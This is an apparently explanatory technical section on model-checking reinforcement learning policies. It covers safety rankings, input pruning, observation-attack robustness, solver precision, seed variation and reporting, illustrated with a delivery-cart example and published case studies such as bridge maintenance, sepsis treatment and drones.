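The rank scores decisions rather than inputs, but it combines well with a score for inputs. An input matters for safety in a state if swapping its value changes the action there and the choice of action affects the risk. On the cart, this test excludes the two full-tank states and keeps the other three. For the sepsis policy, it would distinguish states where the policy uses the fluid reading to choose between life-saving and harmful treatments from states where it uses the reading to choose between two equally good ones. Because that policy is optimal, the rank would also be exactly how much the chance of survival falls if the worst action is chosen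 once.

Pranger and colleagues developed the ranking to verify a policy with few queries. Their algorithm computes the lowest and highest probability of staying safe, queries the policy in the highest-ranked states, removes the actions it doesn't choose, and repeats. With one query at a time, the cart's probability of never being stranded narrows as follows:

| Queried state | Policy's action | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
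|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | – | 0.77 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | refuel | 0.87 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | refuel | 0.93 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | drive | 0.93 | 1 |
| (3, 0) | drive | 0.93 | 0.93 |

If the operator requires a safety probability of at least 0.9 from the start, two queries are enough to prove that the policy meets this requirement. The order of the queries also shows where the risk comes from. At first (3, 0) has rank 0, since the cart could still avoid every risk later. Once a query has shown that the policy drives with 2 units left, starting the first job lowers the safety probability by 0.07 while refuelling forever does not lower it, so the rank of (3, 0) rises to 0.07.

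The first experiment used a small grid with lava and slippery tiles, in which an agent has 196 possible states. The algorithm classified all of them after 33 queries, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. Querying in random order meant querying almost every state. This policy had always started from the same place during training. A second policy, trained from random starting states, was safe wherever safety was possible.

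The second experiment covered five drone policies, each for a different noise level (the strength of the wind disturbance), in a model with 25,517 states. The drone had to avoid buildings and stay inside the area with probability at least 0.95. At the three lowest noise levels, the policies met this requirement from every state in which any policy could. The algorithm found 15 states at noise level 0.75 and 775 at level 1.0 in which the policy was unsafe although a safe alternative existed. For the policy at noise level 0.25, the ranking cut the running time from about 30 minutes to 4.5 minutes.

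A skiing game with about 2.2 million states was too large for Pranger and colleagues to test every important state individually, so they grouped similar states. They ran the policy from 20% of the states in each group and marked the whole group as unsafe if any run ended in a collision. This reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five, but the result is no longer a proof, because a group can pass when its only dangerous states are among the untested 80%.

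The ranking requires safety probabilities for the entire MDP, including states the policy never visits. It therefore reduces the number of policy queries but not memory use, and it would fail on the large collision-avoidance model for which Storm could build only the policy's chain. Permutation importance requires only that chain, so an analyst with a model of this size can still find the states in which an input changes the action, and then estimate the effect on safety by checking one changed decision at a time.

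## Checking a result before relying on it

Different measures of the same input often give different results. In their 2024 pruning study, Gross and Spieker removed the selling price from a stock-trading policy, and the policy's probability of avoiding bankruptcy stayed at 1. In the 2022 attack study, Gross and colleagues found that errors of at most one unit in the selling price could raise the probability of bankruptcy to 0.81. The two studies used separately trained policies, so these results only suggest that both could hold for a single policy.

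Pruning an input can make a policy safer even when small errors in that input make it riskier. With its fuel input pruned, the delivery cart always reads its fuel as 0, so it refuels forever and is never stranded. Repeating one action like this is harmless if the action happens to be safe. The worst one-unit error in the fuel reading raises the risk of being stranded from 0.07 to 0.13, because the cart works normally most of the time and makes a mistake at the worst moment. A trader that always saw a price of zero might stop trading and keep its starting capital. Gross and Spieker don't report which actions the pruned trader took. Checking a second property, such as the probability that its capital ever grows, would show whether it still traded.

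Pruning tests a constant reading of 0, while the worst-case check with ε = 1 tests only readings within one unit of the true value, so neither measure bounds the other. A worst-case check over the feature's whole range covers both cases.

The bridge-maintenance study *COOL-MC* has a similar conflict within one policy. The policy plans the upkeep of three bridges over 20 years and takes each bridge's condition as input, on a scale from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent). Gross ranked the inputs by gradient, which is how steeply the network's output changes with each input. Bridge 1's condition scored 2.09, against 1.28 and 0.88 for the other two bridges. Yet when he reduced the scale for bridge 1's condition to three levels, the probability that any bridge fails fell only from 0.03547 to 0.03542.

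The coarse reading still gives the policy the bridge's approximate condition, so this test shows only that the policy doesn't need the exact rating. Fixing bridge 1's reading at 9 and rebuilding the chain would show whether the policy needs that bridge's condition at all. The gradient can also mislead, because the output can change without changing the action. One of the seven inputs is a flag that is false at the first step and true afterward, so it can't inform any later decision. Its gradient score is still 0.64, almost three quarters of the score for bridge 3's condition.

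Impossible combinations of inputs can also distort a test. In one test, Gross froze the input for the position in the four-year budget cycle and let the year advance, which produced combinations that never occur. The changes in spending that he found may partly be the network's response to those combinations. He avoided this problem in another test by shifting the year input in multiples of four, so that it always fell in the last four years of the plan but still agreed with the cycle input. The failure probability in that test rose from 0.036 to 0.075.

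Agreement between measures can mislead too. In the sepsis study by Gross, pruning and permutation importance both ranked the previous fluid dose first. Both methods replace one input and leave correlated inputs unchanged, so they can share an error. None of the three 2026 case studies includes an attack or a worst-case check, although the sepsis and platelet studies mention that the tool offers them, so a direct comparison of pruning and attacks on one policy is missing.

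### Rules that correct results must obey

Some errors are easy to spot because they break simple rules:

- Mapping every reading to itself must reproduce the original probability and the original number of states.
- Every result must lie between the Pmin and Pmax of the full MDP.
- The worst-case interval must contain the original probability and the result of every attack on that feature within ε. It can only widen as ε grows.
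- The probabilities of two outcomes that exclude each other, such as stranded and done, must not add up to more than 1.

The smart-grid figures in the attack study fail this kind of check, and the baseline is probably a misprint. Counts are also worth comparing. In the bridge study, the gradient ranking covers "all 22,394 reachable states", but the chain for bridge failure has 27,856. In one place the platelet study *COOL-MC* reports seven order sizes that the policy never uses, and in another it reports six. These differences may be harmless slips or the result of using different chains, but only the saved output of each run could show which.

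An error that affects every run in the same way can pass all these tests. Suppose the cart's network takes fuel as its first input and jobs as its second, but the checker supplies them in the opposite order. The network then treats the job count, which starts at 0, as the fuel level, so the cart refuels forever. Its computed risk of being stranded is 0, which looks excellent. Simulating the policy in its training environment would expose the mistake, because the cart would make deliveries there. With 10,000 simulated runs, an estimate of a 0.13 risk has a standard error of about 0.003, which is precise enough to catch most mistakes in the setup.

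### Actions that the model replaces

A changed reading can make the policy request an action that the true state doesn't allow. When this happens, the bridge model carries out the first available action in alphabetical order, which is to do nothing on all three bridges. This rule may have affected the study's results even with true readings.

The three bridges share a budget of 10 units for each four-year period. The policy's most common choice, in 33.6% of states, is minor maintenance on bridges 1 and 2 and major maintenance on bridge 3. This combination costs 4 units, so only 2 units remain after two such years. If the policy chooses it again, the model applies no maintenance and the budget stays at 2.

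Gross reports a probability of about one in a million that the budget ever reaches zero, and he reads this as conservative spending. It could equally mean that the model rejected requests that exceeded the remaining budget. When he replaced all minor maintenance with major maintenance, which costs twice as much, the probability rose only to about 22 in a million. That is surprisingly low for a policy that spends conservatively, but easy to explain if the model rejects expensive requests.

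He also found no state in which the policy chose to do nothing. If those labels record the action the network requested rather than the one the model carried out, they would hide every replacement. To detect replacements, one can label each state where the two actions differ and compute the probability of reaching such a state. If that probability is high, the results describe the replacement rule as much as the policy.

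### Time and memory

The 2022 tool paper *COOL-MC* lists the size of each model and the time needed on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. These are some of its results:

| Model | MDP states | MDP transitions | Chain states | Chain transitions | Building (s) | Checking (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 39,608 | 252 | 507 | 4.8 | 0 |
| James Bond (Atari) | 172,032 | 3,182,592 | 159,744 | 1,105,920 | 1,997 | 0.28 |
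| Collision, 10×10 grid | 1,077,628 | 118,595,768 | 1,000,000 | 29,256,683 | 3,106 | 226 |
| Collision, 11×11 grid | 1,885,813 | 211,956,692 | 1,771,561 | 52,433,826 | 3,909 | 314 |
| Collision, 12×12 grid | 3,148,444 | 359,797,152 | 2,985,984 | 89,198,366 | 6,619 | failed |

Building the chain takes most of the time because the tool must query the network in every state. In the collision task, the agent and two obstacles have two coordinates each, and the policy can reach every combination, so an n×n grid gives n⁶ states. A 20×20 grid would have 64 million states.

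Robustness tests multiply the time needed, because each combination of feature and ε needs its own chain. The collision task has seven features, so attacking each with two values of ε, plus one run with true readings, requires 15 chains. On the 11×11 grid, these would take almost 18 hours if each chain took as long as the first.

Runs with changed readings can also be slower. In the bridge study, checking budget exhaustion took 44 seconds with true readings and between 1,788 and 2,540 seconds with the cycle input frozen. The chains with the frozen input were about the same size or smaller, so the extra time probably came from the code that changes the readings. Timing one changed run before planning a large batch is sensible.

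A worst-case model needs more memory than an attacked chain because it keeps every action that some permitted reading can trigger, and every state those actions lead to. On the 10×10 grid, the full MDP has four times as many transitions as the policy's chain, since the agent can move in four directions. If false readings could trigger all four moves in most states, the worst-case model would approach 119 million transitions, and checking failed with 89 million on the 12×12 grid. It can therefore be possible to compute an attack score for a policy when the model needed to prove its robustness is too large to check.

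Storing the network's outputs saves time, and so does reusing models. The worst-case model for ε = 2 contains the one for ε = 1, so the tool can extend the smaller model. If the whole MDP fits in memory, the tool can build it once and select different actions for each test. If the model is too large for these methods, a step bound or a smaller version of the environment may help, but the result then applies only to that number of steps or to the smaller environment.

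### What "exact" covers

For a chain with loops, the accuracy of a probability described as exact depends on how the checker solves the equations. Value iteration starts at 0 and stops when an update changes the values by less than a threshold, such as 10⁻⁶, but the values may still not be close to the right answer when it stops.

Suppose the cart has only one job to do and its gauge reads two units low, but at each step it has a one-in-ten-million chance of showing the true value. When the tank is full, the gauge nearly always reads 1, so the cart refuels. Eventually the gauge reads correctly and the cart drives and finishes the job, so P(F done) is 1. Value iteration can stop far below 1, because each update raises the initial state's value by only about 10⁻⁷. A checker that stops when the absolute change falls below 10⁻⁶ stops almost at once and returns a value close to 0. If the same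 threshold applies to the relative change, the checker stops at about 0.09.

The cart's chain has no loop when the readings are true, so this can't happen. False readings often create loops, as when a policy keeps repeating a useless action, so the probability computed with them may be less accurate than the original one. Part of the difference between the two probabilities would then be numerical error.

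Hensel and colleagues describe two remedies in Storm, both available as command-line options. The `--sound` option computes a lower and an upper bound and stops only when the two are close enough. In the example, simple iteration from both sides would take about 140 million updates, though solving the loop as an equation gives the answer immediately. The `--exact` option uses rational arithmetic, which stores probabilities as fractions, and returns exactly 7/100 for the original cart. The fractions can become very long in large models, so this option is best for small models and for spot checks.

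In the bridge study, Gross compares probabilities between 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ and 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ without stating the solver's precision. An absolute threshold of 10⁻⁶ would be too coarse to separate most of them. This model is probably easy to solve accurately, because the year advances at every step and no path can return to an earlier state, so a single backward pass would be accurate to many digits. Repeating one of the calculations in rational arithmetic would confirm this.

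Even a perfect solver computes the probability only for the model and property as written. In the platelet model, a single transition subtracts the day's demand and adds the order that arrives the next morning. If the store holds 5 units, demand is 9, and an order of 10 is on its way, the stock goes from 5 to 10 in one step. Four units of demand go unmet, but the model never enters a state with an empty store.

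The policy's stockout probability of 2.9% therefore leaves out every shortage where a delivery restocks the blood bank by morning. It mainly counts shortages on weekends, when the blood bank can't order. The penalty used in training includes the other shortages, so the policy had a reason to avoid them, but nobody has computed their probability. Adding a variable that records unmet demand would make that possible. The pruning results may have the same gap, since an input could affect weekday shortages without affecting the property that was checked.

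The numbers in a model also have limited precision. The bridge study's deterioration rates are invented, as Gross points out, and the sepsis model comes from patients treated between 2001 and 2012. For the cart, suppose the 10% chance that a job uses 3 units was estimated from 100 jobs, 10 of which used 3 units. A 95% confidence interval for that chance then runs from about 5% to 18%. If the chance of a 2-unit job rises or falls to compensate, the cart's risk is anywhere between 0.03 and 0.12. The damage from the worst one-unit gauge error also varies, from about 0.04 to 0.08, so there is no point in quoting either result to five decimal places.

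### Differences between training runs

Retraining a network with a different random seed can produce a policy that earns the same reward but behaves differently. Most of these studies report a single policy per task. The attack study used seed 128 for every training run, and the bridge study used seed 42 throughout.

Suppose three training runs taught the cart to drive at different fuel readings. A one-unit gauge error then has these worst effects:

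| Lowest reading at which the cart drives | P(F stranded), true readings | Highest P(F stranded), ε = 1 | Lowest P(F done), ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.77 |

The most cautious cart is the safest when its gauge is correct, but it is also the only one that can fail to deliver anything when the gauge is off by one unit. An analyst who trained only this cart might conclude that carts in general are fragile in that way.

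The published results hint at how large such differences can be. In the collision task, the policy that Gross and Spieker pruned has a 0.32 probability of colliding within 100 steps. The figure for the attack study's policy on the same task was probably about 0.01, once the apparent misprint is corrected. The two grids may have differed in size or slipperiness, so training may not explain the whole gap.

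The number of policies to train depends on the claim. An operator who will install one particular network needs a result only for that network. Supporting a claim about a training method, such as "retraining against attacks makes policies robust", requires many training runs. If ten policies all pass a test, up to 26% of training runs could still produce a policy that fails, at 95% confidence. Reporting every policy's result is better than an average, because one bad policy in ten may matter more than the other nine.

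A result applies only to the policy the checker examined, which may differ from the one in use. The 2022 and 2024 experiments used deep Q-learning, which picks the action with the highest value. The three studies from 2026 used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a training method whose policies normally draw actions at random, but they define the policy they verify as deterministic. A hospital or road authority that installed the random version would need a new calculation, because the two versions can have collision probabilities as different as 0 and 1, as in the Crazy Climber example.

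### How independent the evidence is

All six studies cited in this section share an author, Dennis Gross, and use COOL-MC with Storm, so a mistake in COOL-MC's model builder could affect every result. The early benchmarks are mostly small games, and the later case studies cover one policy each. No other group seems to have published a replication of the pruning or attack scores.

Other groups have tested related ideas with their own tools. Zhang and colleagues independently worked out the worst-case attack on a policy's observations, Păsăreanu and colleagues used PRISM to measure the effect of camera errors, and Pranger and colleagues ranked decisions by their effect on safety. These results support the underlying mathematics, but they don't establish whether a pruning score from COOL-MC is correct or how often it would mislead an engineer.

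The method has also spread to other kinds of policy. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* applied it in 2025 to policies that run on quantum circuits, and *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* applied it in 2026 to policies written by language models. This suggests that the chain construction is flexible, as expected, since it needs only a policy's next action. It is weaker evidence about the scores, which someone else would need to check by computing them on the same policies.

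A partial replication takes little work. Someone can export the chain from Storm and check it with PRISM, which tests the solver but not the model builder. Writing a separate program that queries the network and builds the chain tests both. The code for the three case studies is public, so another group could also retrain the policies with new seeds and see which findings still hold.

### What to report

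A reader needs the following information to judge or repeat a measurement. The right-hand column gives it for the delivery cart.

| Item | Delivery cart |
|---|---|
| Safety property | P(F stranded), no step bound, because normal runs end |
| Second property | P(F done) |
| Model | 2 jobs, tank of 3 units; a job uses 1, 2 or 3 units with probability 0.7, 0.2 or 0.1 |
| Source of the probabilities | Invented for the example; real use would need measured rates with confidence intervals |
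| Policy | Deterministic rule: drive at a reading of 2 or more, otherwise refuel |
| Number of policies and seeds | One rule written by hand; no training |
| Changed input | Fuel reading only; job count always correct |
| Permitted error | ε = 1, may differ at every step, clipped to the range 0 to 3 |
| Impossible observations | Allowed, such as 2 units before the first job |
| Unavailable actions | None; driving and refuelling are always possible during a run |
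| Result with true readings | Stranded 0.07, done 0.93 |
| Range over all policies | Stranded 0 to 0.23, done 0 to 1 |
| Gradient attack, ε = 1 | Stranded 0.06 (−0.01), done 0.94 (+0.01) |
| Worst case, ε = 1 | Stranded 0 to 0.13 (−0.07 to +0.06), done 0.87 to 1 |
| Fuel input pruned (reads 0) | Stranded 0, done 0; the cart refuels forever |
| Solver | Exact fractions by hand; no loops with true readings or with ε = 1 |
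| Size | 7 states, both in the MDP and in the chain with true readings |
| Independent check | Anyone can enter the PRISM model from the first section and compare |
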